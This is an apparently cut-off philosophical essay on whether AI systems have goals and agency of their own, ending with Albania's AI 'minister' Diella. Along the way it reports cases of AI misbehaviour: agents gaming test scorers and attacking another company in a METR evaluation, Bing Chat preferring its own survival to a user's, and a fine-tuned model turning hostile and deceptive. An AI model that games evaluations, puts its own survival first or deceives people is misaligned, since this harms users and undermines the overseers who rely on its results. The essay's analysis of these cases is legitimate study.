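The article supports the third premise with a comparison to football. A player tries to run past an opponent in order to score. The article calls this sub-goal "literally meaningless" without the larger goal, and describes scoring as just getting a ball across a line unless there is a game to play. Similarly, the permit office's configuration C asks how high the garage will be in order to complete the form, and it completes the form because the resident wants to apply. The question about height would have no point without her request.

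This is a good account of how sub-goals depend on larger goals, but it applies equally to people, and it does not show that whoever has the sub-goal must also have the larger goal. A club might field a player only to sell shirts, and she might not care about shirts, but she is still trying to get past her opponent. A supporter of the objection can reply that she has some further aim of her own, such as earning her wages, and that configuration C has none. That may be right, but it repeats the second premise, so the football comparison adds no support to the argument.

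The second premise also appears in public debate. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports the view that AI agents have no innate preferences, accomplish "goals set by humans", and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. This warning makes sense only if someone could build agents with innate preferences, which implies that the lack of them is a feature of current designs that might change.

Rehak (2025) observes in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that when a system fails to do its job, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it until it serves their purpose, as they would with any tool. But employers also retrain staff who keep making mistakes, so being adjusted to serve someone else's purpose doesn't make something a tool. Rehak also argues that calling such a system an independent agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and run it for their own purposes. This is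 a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that the description is false.

### Inherited goals

The usual reply to the first premise is that people did not choose their basic drives either. Evolution gave them desires for food, warmth and company, and their upbringing added others. If coming from outside were enough to make a goal someone else's, nobody would have goals of their own.

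A supporter of the objection could answer that evolution has no purposes, so a person's hunger does not serve anyone else's purpose in the way that configuration C's filing serves the resident's. This is a real difference, but it does not always decide whose goal it is. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to be a violinist because they want a famous child. At thirty she still practises every day, although her parents have long since lost interest. The ambition is now her own, even though her parents gave it to her for their own reasons.

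One explanation is that she would carry on without them. By this standard, the aim of filing the application belongs to the resident, provided configuration C stops when she changes her mind. But the model may also have priorities that do not depend on her. If its developers trained it never to put a false statement on a form, it might refuse to do so whatever she or the city wanted, and it would keep refusing even if the developers went out of business.

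The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a more demanding explanation. In his view, a desire is fully a person's own when she also wants that desire to move her to act. An addict who hates his craving does not identify with it, whereas the violinist is glad to be ambitious. A language model can easily write that it endorses its priorities, but training can produce that statement as well as the priorities themselves. Researchers would therefore need to show that the endorsement affected what the model did next.

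The article in Information Age offers a third explanation. It argues that living things generate goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep their bodies alive, and that nothing of the kind happens in an AI agent. Shea similarly holds that only living things have purposes of their own. This answers the reply about evolution, but it also shifts the focus of the objection from where the goal came from to whether the system needs anything.

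### Aims that nobody chose

Training may also give a system aims that its developers never wanted. A football coach who praises players only for scoring may end up with a striker who shoots when she should pass. Similarly, training that rewards high scores may strengthen any habit that raises them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described a possible case of AI agents having goals of their own in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes METR's finding that agents which attacked another company during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" lie behind such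 behaviour and how training produced them.

Whether an aim like this is derived depends on why the agents studied the scorer. They may have done so only because they had been told to pass the test. In that case the aim would be a sub-goal, and the third premise would cover it, even though nobody expected it. Alternatively, training on scored tasks may have given them a general tendency to find out how their work is scored. Researchers could test for this tendency by giving the agents a task in which the score has no consequences and telling them so. If the agents still looked for the scorer, their behavior would be harder to explain by their instructions.

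If they did have that aim, nobody set it for them in the ordinary sense, because nobody meant to give it to them. The second premise would then be false of these agents. Someone could still call the aim derived because it came from training, but in that sense the bad habits a striker picks up in training are derived too.

It also matters whether the tendency is an aim or only a fault. A kitchen scale that reads five grams too high has a fault that nobody chose, but it is not trying to mislead the cook. The agents' tendency would be more than a fault if they found new ways to reach the scorer whenever someone blocked the old ones. That would show they had an aim nobody had set, but a follower of Frankfurt would want to know more before calling it the agents' own.

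### The standard theory of action

The Information Age article argues that because AI systems have no goals of their own, they have no mental states, and nothing in them could be conscious. It starts with the view of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano that every mental state is about something. It adds that thinking about a thing means trying to pick it out, and that trying requires a goal.

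The weakest part of the argument is the claim that all thinking involves trying. A tune can come into someone's head while they are trying to concentrate on something else. Some theories also explain how a state can be about something without mentioning goals, for instance by saying that the state carries information about the thing or that the thing causes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys several of these theories and argues that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations.

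An older argument goes in the opposite direction, from missing mental states to missing actions:

1. Something acts only if it does something intentionally.
2. Doing something intentionally requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. AI systems have no mental states.

If all three premises are true, AI systems do not act, and a program that files a form causes an effect without intending it, as a river does when it carves a valley.

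The first two premises come from the standard theory of action, which philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Her best-known example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's tank. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house. These are four descriptions of one action, which may be intentional under some descriptions and not others. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is filling the tank intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally.

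Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) added that a reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action would satisfy it, and that together they cause the action. A man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. He also alerts a prowler outside, whom he doesn't know about. Alerting the prowler is still something he did, because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which he did intentionally. Anscombe did not think reasons were causes, so the usual causal version of the theory is closer to Davidson's.

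The mental states must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Similarly, if a stored instruction to withdraw an application were so long that it crashed the system, and the crash deleted the application, the instruction would have caused the withdrawal, but the program would not have carried it out.

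Anscombe's question appears to apply to configuration C. If the resident asks why it wants to know the garage's height, it can answer that the form requires the figure. But Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing without observing themselves, and a model might make up a plausible reason afterwards. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) discusses experiments in which a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and measured the effect on the model's reports about itself. The results suggested that the model had a limited and very unreliable ability to report its internal states.

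### Johnson and Véliz on moral agency

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Carissa Véliz deny that computer systems have moral agency. This is a narrower claim than saying that computers cannot act.

In "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006), Johnson breaks the traditional account of moral agency into five conditions. The first is that the agent has internal states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The other four are that the agent does something outwardly, that its internal states cause this behaviour, that the behaviour has an effect, and that the effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson accepts that computer systems can meet the last four conditions but argues that they fail the first because they have no mental states. Even if some of their states counted as mental, Johnson adds, they would not have intentions that arise from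 freedom.

Johnson still distinguishes computers from rocks, because people design computers to behave in certain ways, so their behaviour reflects human intentions. Johnson holds that when someone uses a program to do something, the designer, the program and the user all contribute to the action and all deserve moral scrutiny.

The appeal to freedom is hard to assess because it is unclear what a free program would be like. Rehak makes the related point that AI systems behave deterministically and that any variation in ChatGPT's answers comes from randomness its developers built in. Drawing on Dennett's work, List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the question is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. On his account, it doesn't matter whether the underlying algorithm is indeterministic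 or its behaviour unpredictable. His proposal avoids making human freedom depend on an unsettled question in physics, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that freedom is more than a useful way of explaining behaviour.

In "Moral Zombies: Why Algorithms Are Not Moral Agents" (2021), Véliz argues that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable because they cannot feel. She compares them to moral zombies, imaginary beings that behave like moral people but have no experiences. A moral zombie, she argues, could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires knowing what pain is like. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. In her view, a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so it cannot act for moral reasons.

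People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to injure others, which is a difficulty for Véliz's argument. She could answer that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief or fear. Even if she is right, her conclusion leaves room for agents that are not moral agents, such as a chess program, which can try to win without knowing what pain is like.

### Beliefs and desires in a text file

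Functionalists reject the third premise, that AI systems have no mental states. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causes, its effects and how it combines with other mental states. The belief that it is raining usually comes from seeing or hearing rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads people to pick up an umbrella. Functionalists count anything that plays this role as that belief, whether it consists of brain cells or computer memory.

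Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this kind of reasoning to what they call language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and then the program repeats four steps:

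1. It records what the character observes as sentences in a memory file.
2. The language model scores the memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the situation.
3. The model draws broader conclusions from them, for example about the character's relationships.
4. The model writes a plan for the day and revises it if something unexpected happens.

One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met all the other residents, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

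Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the character believes something when its memory file contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something when the file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". On Robert Stalnaker's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the character had this disposition. Dennett's intentional stance gives the same result, because little besides the goal of a party would connect a whole day of the character's conversations.

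A shopping list also records what someone wants, but nobody thinks the list itself wants anything. A list does nothing until a person reads it, whereas in Smallville the program passes the file to the model and carries out the plan that comes back. Researchers could test how much the file affects the character's behaviour by changing the goal to cancelling the party. If the character then told people not to come, the recorded desire would be controlling its behaviour. If it kept inviting them, the behaviour would probably come more from the stories about Valentine's Day in the model's training data.

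Smallville's characters may not have desires under some theories of desire. According to the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a program without experiences would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it. They add that if intelligent aliens arrived, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. The duty example is more convincing because it counts against the hedonic theory even for humans. Someone might reply to the alien example that the aliens' behaviour would also be evidence of consciousness.

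Desires also differ from intentions. Someone can want both to go out and to stay in, but once she intends to go out, she has settled the matter and can start getting ready. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams considers whether language models have internal states that direct behaviour, support planning and involve this kind of commitment. He finds that current models resemble a being with intentions in some respects but not in others.

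Rehak says that AI systems contain no internal representation of their situation. This now looks too strong for at least some models, since Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of a maze from the activity of a model moving through it. But the derived-goal objection still applies under functionalism. Smallville's designers wrote the party into the character's description, so even if the character really wanted to hold a party, the designers had given it that goal.

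### Agency without intention

Another way to resist the argument is to deny its first premise and accept that some things act without intending anything. Frankfurt gave the example of a spider, which guides the movement of its legs when it walks but not when the wind moves them. It would be odd to insist that the spider must form an intention before it walks.

Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, because they learn to produce outputs according to how well the results serve a goal. If such a system also uses a model of its surroundings to compare actions before choosing one, Butlin thinks it may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Leonard Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and direct influence on the world. A system can therefore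 be an agent in several respects but weak at acting for reasons.

Both accounts require much less for action than Davidson's does, and a critic may say that they describe something other than action. The best defence is that any theory of action must account for animals and small children. If the standard theory excludes the spider, it covers at most one sophisticated kind of action, and a program that didn't meet its conditions might still act in the way the spider does.

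In a 2023 article on ChatGPT and similar systems, Luciano Floridi argued that people had built systems that can act successfully without being intelligent or understanding anything, which he called agency without intelligence. On this view, a model can be an agent even if critics are right that it understands nothing.

Maud van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, makes two criticisms. The first is that a language model does not produce meaningful text alone, because a person has to write a suitable prompt, check the answer and know what to correct. Van Lier therefore attributes the text to a "collaborative agent" made up of the person and the model, with the person in charge, and holds that this larger agent has some intelligence. The concept of a collaborative agent comes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who used it for automated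 cars and weapons.

This criticism was stronger in 2023, when most people used language models one question at a time. In an agent loop, a model may carry out a long series of steps after a single instruction. A person still sets the task and may check the result, but a translator's client does the same, and nobody concludes that the translator has no agency.

Van Lier's second criticism is that Floridi's idea of an agent is too broad to explain anything. In an earlier paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders had defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and conceded that by this definition a man called Jan is no different from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that one might as well call both of them causes. The criticism is fair to the opening definition but less fair to the whole paper, because Floridi and Sanders then add requirements that depend on the level of abstraction,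 which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at.

Van Lier proposes instead that an agent is something that things can be "up to". She takes this from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that an agent settles at least how it acts. A hungry animal has to eat, but it can settle when to eat and which route to take to its food. Van Lier combines this with an idea of Edmund Husserl's. On her account, an agent behaves in stable patterns, which come from the kind of thing it is, its personal history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from them.

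She sees arguments on both sides about language models. Their outputs follow probabilities and include some randomness, which resembles a stable pattern with room for departures. But she asks whether a model can choose not to respond, and whether training on a body of text amounts to a personal history.

Randomness seems to be the wrong test for agency. Suppose the permit office set configuration C to always pick the most probable token, so that it filled in the same form the same way every time. If C was an agent before, it is hard to believe that this change would stop it from being one. If it was not, adding randomness would not make it one, since a roulette wheel can also depart from its usual pattern without anything being up to the wheel.

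### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of these disagreements concern what AI systems are like, and others concern what "own" and "intend" mean.

| Question | Type of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does training produce aims that nobody chose? | Fact | Changing the rewards or instructions and seeing what the system still pursues |
| Do a program's recorded desires control what it does? | Fact | Editing the record and comparing behaviour |
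| Does an AI system feel anything? | Fact | No agreed test exists |
| Is a goal someone's own if another person gave it to them? | Meaning of "own" | Comparing cases such as the violinist's |
| Does intending something require consciousness or freedom? | Meaning of "intend" | Comparing cases such as the spider's |

The two types are easy to confuse. The Information Age article denies that configuration C has goals, and Butlin allows that similar systems might, but both positions could be compatible with the same prediction, that it will ask for the height and then file the form. Similarly, TIME reports that philosophers disagree about whether minds are rare or common in the universe, often because they define "mind" differently.

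Disputes about meaning can still have better and worse answers. It would be a bad definition of "own" that implied the violinist had no ambitions of her own, or a bad definition of "intend" that applied to the kitchen scale.

Fenoglio thinks both sides are wrong to look for agency inside the system, because agency is a standing that people give one another and no internal capacity could amount to it. To make a commitment, for example, one must belong to a practice in which others can challenge what one says and impose consequences. If configuration C writes that it will file the form by Friday and doesn't, the resident can complain to the city, but she cannot hold the program accountable. Fenoglio says no improvement in behaviour could change this, though he leaves open whether future institutions might.

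This is a good account of promising, and it explains why a more capable model would not automatically be able to make promises. It is less convincing about goals, because a wolf can try to catch a deer without taking part in any practice of giving and asking for reasons.

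## Whether there is a single self with something at stake

Some philosophers think an agent has to keep itself in existence, and that its goals are its own because they come from that need. A wolf that never catches a deer will starve, but Configuration C could fail to file any forms all year and still run the next morning if someone switched it on. These philosophers think this difference matters more than any score for planning or autonomy. Their view also requires a single thing that keeps itself in existence, and with a language model it is hard to say what that thing would be.

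### Agency in a bacterium

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde looked for what earlier definitions of agency had in common. They found that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms, and they turned this into three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't depend on an observer in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to mark her off, and so on without end. This conflicts with the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that somebody always has to choose a system's boundary.

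Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and only steers. Statistics about who influences whom don't capture the idea either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts:

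dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during a period T, where p is part of Q

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its surroundings and *Q* is the set of conditions on their interaction. In the first two equations, the system and its surroundings affect each other. In the third, the system alters some of the conditions for a time. The surroundings usually have no matching equation. When the diver pushes off, her muscles take her from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down.

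Normativity means that a system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease do not meet it either. She is the source of the tremors, but they are not aimed at anything.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
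|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person having Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that produces the parts of the cell, including the membrane, which holds in the chemicals the reactions need. The cell therefore makes its own boundary. Sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it because of what the reactions need to continue, whatever anyone else thinks. If the reactions stop for good, the cell falls apart. As the bacterium swims, it changes how often its flagella (the tails that drive it) reverse their rotation, which tends to take it toward more sugar.

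The full definition requires a network of interdependent processes, each of which would run down without the others, and behaviour that helps keep some of them going. It does not mention chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, and that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form such a network.

### A language model under the same conditions

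Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the conditions to ChatGPT and concluded that it is not an autonomous agent. It fails the individuality condition because engineers build and maintain it, and its own activity does not produce or even affect it. Barandiaran and Almendros also found it difficult to say what the system is. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

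Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails on normativity because nothing it does puts it at risk. Its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it in training. They also cite as evidence that a model can often find its mistakes when someone asks it to, but not otherwise. This evidence is getting weaker because, as they acknowledge, developers now often build self-checking into models that reason step by step. Their main argument does not depend on it, since a model that checks its sums still loses nothing by getting them wrong.

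Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model partly meets the asymmetry condition. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, but each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model helps set the conditions for its later steps. Additions such as memory, planning and tools strengthen this. They compare a bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain his lost agency.

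Suppose the permit office gives configuration C a file for notes. On Monday, C writes that the resident has not confirmed the height of her garage, and on Tuesday it reads the note and asks her. C has changed a condition of its next interaction, so it arguably shows asymmetry. The notes and the model's outputs also depend on each other, a little like the membrane and the reactions in a cell. But the notes do not decay when the model stops, and the model does not decay if someone deletes the notes. The resident and the city still set the standard for success.

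The city could change this by making configuration C pay for its computing out of filing fees and shutting it down if the money ran out. Bad work would then threaten its operation, and adjusting its work to stay solvent would be rather like a cell swimming towards sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues could not reject this program merely for being software. The violinist's ambition became her own even though it came from her parents, so it would be a weak objection that the fee rule came from the city. A better objection is that a program can restart unchanged after a shutdown, so it has less to lose than a cell. This is still a difference of degree, because some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores.

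### Whether an agent has to maintain itself

A critic can object that these conditions describe life rather than agency. A soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save her friends acts deliberately, but she does not keep herself alive. Barandiaran and Almendros think people also sustain an identity made up of habits, interests and plans, so the soldier might be preserving her identity as a loyal friend. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly traces agency from protocells, which are simple cell-like systems, up to human autonomy.

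This answer makes it harder to exclude software. If a pattern of habits can maintain itself, a program with stable habits and years of notes might seem to qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that a person's habits fade unless she acts on them, whereas a file stays as it is. That is true, but a person whose habits never faded would still be just as much an agent.

The biological account is more convincing about what makes things go well or badly for a system. Sugar benefits the bacterium, but it is hard to see how a garage permit benefits configuration C. The account seems too strict as a test of whether something pursues a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that if an "autonomous agent" is only an automatic system that efficiently carries out a series of tasks, language models with the right additions might already deserve the name. They also suggest that the lack of the stricter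 kind of agency may be a safety feature, since a system that creates its own norms could rebel.

### Organisations without one body or one mind

People say that companies, committees and states want and decide things, though none of these has a single body or brain. In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that organisations and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents. On the account he uses, an agent needs internal states that represent the world, others that motivate it, and the ability to act on both.

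In earlier work, List and Philip Pettit explain why a committee's decisions are more than its members' opinions added up. Suppose a committee of three must grant a permit if the plans are safe and the height is legal, and must otherwise refuse.

| Member | Are the plans safe? | Is the height legal? | Grant the permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
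| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that both requirements for a permit are met but still refuses the permit. To be consistent, it needs a different procedure, such as voting only on the two requirements and granting the permit if both are met. Under that procedure, it grants a permit that most of its members would refuse. Its decision depends on how it is organised as well as on what its members think.

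This is a good reply to anyone who says that an agent must have one body or one mind. It is a weaker reply to anyone who says that an agent must have something at stake, because a company can go bankrupt, and much of what its staff do is meant to prevent that. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that the three conditions are a better basis for treating groups as autonomous agents, and that accounts based on intention cannot support this. List and Tomczyk therefore disagree about why an organisation might be an agent. A language model has a stronger claim to being an agent under List's account than under the one Tomczyk prefers.

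### What the agent would be

With an organisation, it is at least fairly clear which one people mean. With AI this is often unclear, and the question has begun to matter in law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a Californian law on advanced AI, SB 53, asks whether a model might evade human control. The law does not specify how to attribute the evasion when a system runs as millions of instances or starts further agents of its own. (Giving each AI agent an identifier would label whatever the authorities decide to count, but they would have to decide first.)

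The permit office offers several candidates.

| Candidate | In the permit office | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights, or parameters | The one model behind every conversation | They stay the same while the model runs, and support very different behaviour in different conversations |
| One running conversation | The model as it deals with this resident | The service may switch to another model halfway |
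| The character | The polite assistant she seems to be talking to | It can change during a conversation, and appears in many at once |
| The model with its loop and memory | Configuration C and its notes on her application | Someone can copy or edit the notes |
| The company or public body | The developer, or the city | It may not know what happens in any one conversation |

The hardware is unlikely to be a single self. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that one conversation may pass between data centres in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

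Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a conversation. He thinks such an entity continues even if a different model takes over, as long as the new model receives the conversation so far. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks nothing continues, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and he considers this too little for a lasting mind.

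Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores vectors for every token it processes and uses them at later steps. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active before the line began. The stored vectors kept it available until the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to read the text and build its own vectors, and it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model brings a new mind, if there are minds here at all.

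The rabbit example shows something like a plan lasting from one step to the next, but it does not entirely answer Birch, because the same model can rebuild nearly identical vectors from the transcript. He could say that the vectors are only a convenient way of storing what the transcript and the weights already determine. Beckmann and Butlin could answer that the plan still guides the writing, even if the model could easily rebuild it.

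### The character's words

Most people who use a chatbot never consider these questions. *"This Is So Claude!"* (2026) observes that they can recognise Claude by its behaviour without knowing the difference between a model and a conversation. They are recognising a character, and they can easily take what the character says it wants for what the system wants.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds explain why this is risky. A chatbot's developers begin the input with a description of a character, often followed by sample dialogue, and the model continues the text in a way that fits. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly said of a choice between a user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Many AI characters in novels and films say such things, and a model trained on human writing can produce the sentence whether or not anything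 in the system aims to survive.

Shanahan and colleagues think that a model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. If she gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. In their view, the model underneath has no beliefs or goals of its own.

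Even a character that wanted to survive would have to decide what counted as survival. It might try to protect certain servers, every conversation running at the time, only the current conversation, or a saved copy that someone could restart. ChatGPT told the researchers that its "I" could refer either to the instance they were using or to ChatGPT as a whole.

The argument gives strong reason not to rely on a model's words, but it does not rule out that some AI systems have aims, which experiments can look for in what a system does. The game also depends on the chatbot having nowhere to record its choice. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it could write the object down in a hidden monologue, and an agent with a notes file could do the same. They were also writing about models before any reinforcement learning, and say it is unclear how well the comparison holds afterwards. A system can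 still do harm while playing a role. For example, a chatbot with access to email could trick someone into sending money while playing a swindler, and the victim's loss would be real.

### Characters that last

Beckmann and Butlin think later research makes some characters look less fleeting. When researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to express hostility to humans and give deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. The narrow training seems to have brought out a whole character. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from the usual helpful assistant to stranger characters.

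Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and moved the vectors stored for its earlier replies about 15 per cent along the assistant dimension, without changing the transcript. They asked the model ten times who it was. With the original vectors it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the altered vectors it called itself a "language model" every time. The model's character apparently depended partly on the vectors stored for its earlier replies.

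This is the closest thing in a language model to a pattern that sustains itself. But the result comes from one conversation with one model, and a related test suggested that the character is not active while the model reads the user's messages. The character also has no equivalent of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, because it does nothing to keep the conversation open.

If characters are the right things to count, each stretch of a conversation with the same character could be a separate mind, or the helpful assistant could be one mind that appears in every conversation where the model plays it. Beckmann and Butlin take both views seriously but admit a difficulty for the first. A character that takes over halfway through a conversation has access to everything its predecessor stored, so it looks more like a person whose personality has changed than a new mind. They compare this to the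 case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but hardly anyone thinks a different man had taken his place.

### Memory across conversations

Memory and long tasks strengthen the case for counting the model together with its loop and notes. The characters in Smallville, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, all ran on the same language model. One was planning a Valentine's Day party and its neighbours were not because their descriptions and memories differed. If the designers had replaced the model overnight, the character could have read its plans in the morning and carried on inviting people, although a different model might have worded the invitations differently.

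The combined system can last for months, which a single conversation rarely does, and its earlier decisions can shape its later ones. That gives it more of the continuity people expect of an agent, though it doesn't necessarily have anything to lose. It is also easy to copy. If the city duplicated configuration C and its notes to handle a rush of applications, both copies would have the same record of asking the resident about her garage, and neither would have a better claim to be the original. It would then be hard to say which of them had made her a promise. But bacteria also divide in two, so the duplication would not show that neither copy is an agent.

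## When an AI system exercises authority over people

Official authority belongs to an institution rather than to the person in office. If the official who signed the resident's garage permit retires, the permit remains valid because the law treats it as the city's decision. For the same reason, although it may be unclear which copy of a program made a promise, that matters less for official authority. It is harder to say which parts of an official decision a program can carry out and which parts exist only because other people recognise them.

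### The steps of an official decision

A decision about a garage has six steps, whoever takes them.

| Step | In the permit office | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power conferred | A statute lets the city grant or refuse permits | No, only lawmakers can confer the power |
| Facts found | The garage will be 3.5 metres high | Yes, if the records are right |
| Rule applied | A garage more than 3 metres high needs a permit | Yes |
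| Discretion used | The city may allow a high garage where that is fair to the neighbours | It can produce an answer, but the law determines whether that counts as the city's judgement |
| Decision issued | The resident receives a refusal | It can send the letter, but the law determines whether the letter binds her |
| Appeal heard | Someone reconsiders the refusal | It can review the file, but only a body with legal power can overturn the result |

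The first step is purely a matter of status, a standing that something has because others grant it. The philosopher John Searle's usual example is money. A banknote has the same paper and ink as a perfect forgery, but only the banknote counts as money, because of where it came from and what people accept. Competence does not create status either. In the *Pintarich* case, discussed below, the Australian judge Duncan Kerr imagined a dog catcher issuing a tax demand, which the taxpayer could safely ignore even if every figure were right. The taxpayer could likewise ignore a program's tax calculation until the law gives it some standing.

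Discretion is more complicated because it involves both ability and status. Australian tax law lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on late tax if special circumstances make that fair and reasonable, or if it is "otherwise appropriate". Those words don't provide a formula, but a language model could still read a taxpayer's account of his divorce, compare it with earlier cases and recommend an answer, perhaps a better one than a tired official would give. However, the statute requires the Commissioner to be satisfied that one of these conditions is met, and a good recommendation does not show that the Commissioner is satisfied.

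### What Diella was supposed to do

Albania's Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain documents and other state services. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a video message presented in Diella's name in November 2026. The message dates Diella's creation to January 2025 and claims 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents.

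In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Reports differed on what it would do. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports Rama as saying that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. According to Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale*, tenders would pass to AI step by step and AI would handle 95 per cent of procurement, but an official would still sign at the end. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes a more modest, undated statement by Rama that the government was not delegating final decisions or the responsibility of governing, and that Diella's job was to process data quickly.

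A program can do three different jobs in a tender. It can award the contract, which means issuing a decision. It can evaluate the bids and leave an official to sign, in which case it finds the facts, applies the rules and perhaps exercises the discretion. Or it can only process data, which may involve no more than finding facts. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, told El País that the aim was to detect irregularities among bidders and determine whether they met the conditions for entering a tender. That would involve finding facts and applying rules, but not choosing a winner.

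### What Diella has decided

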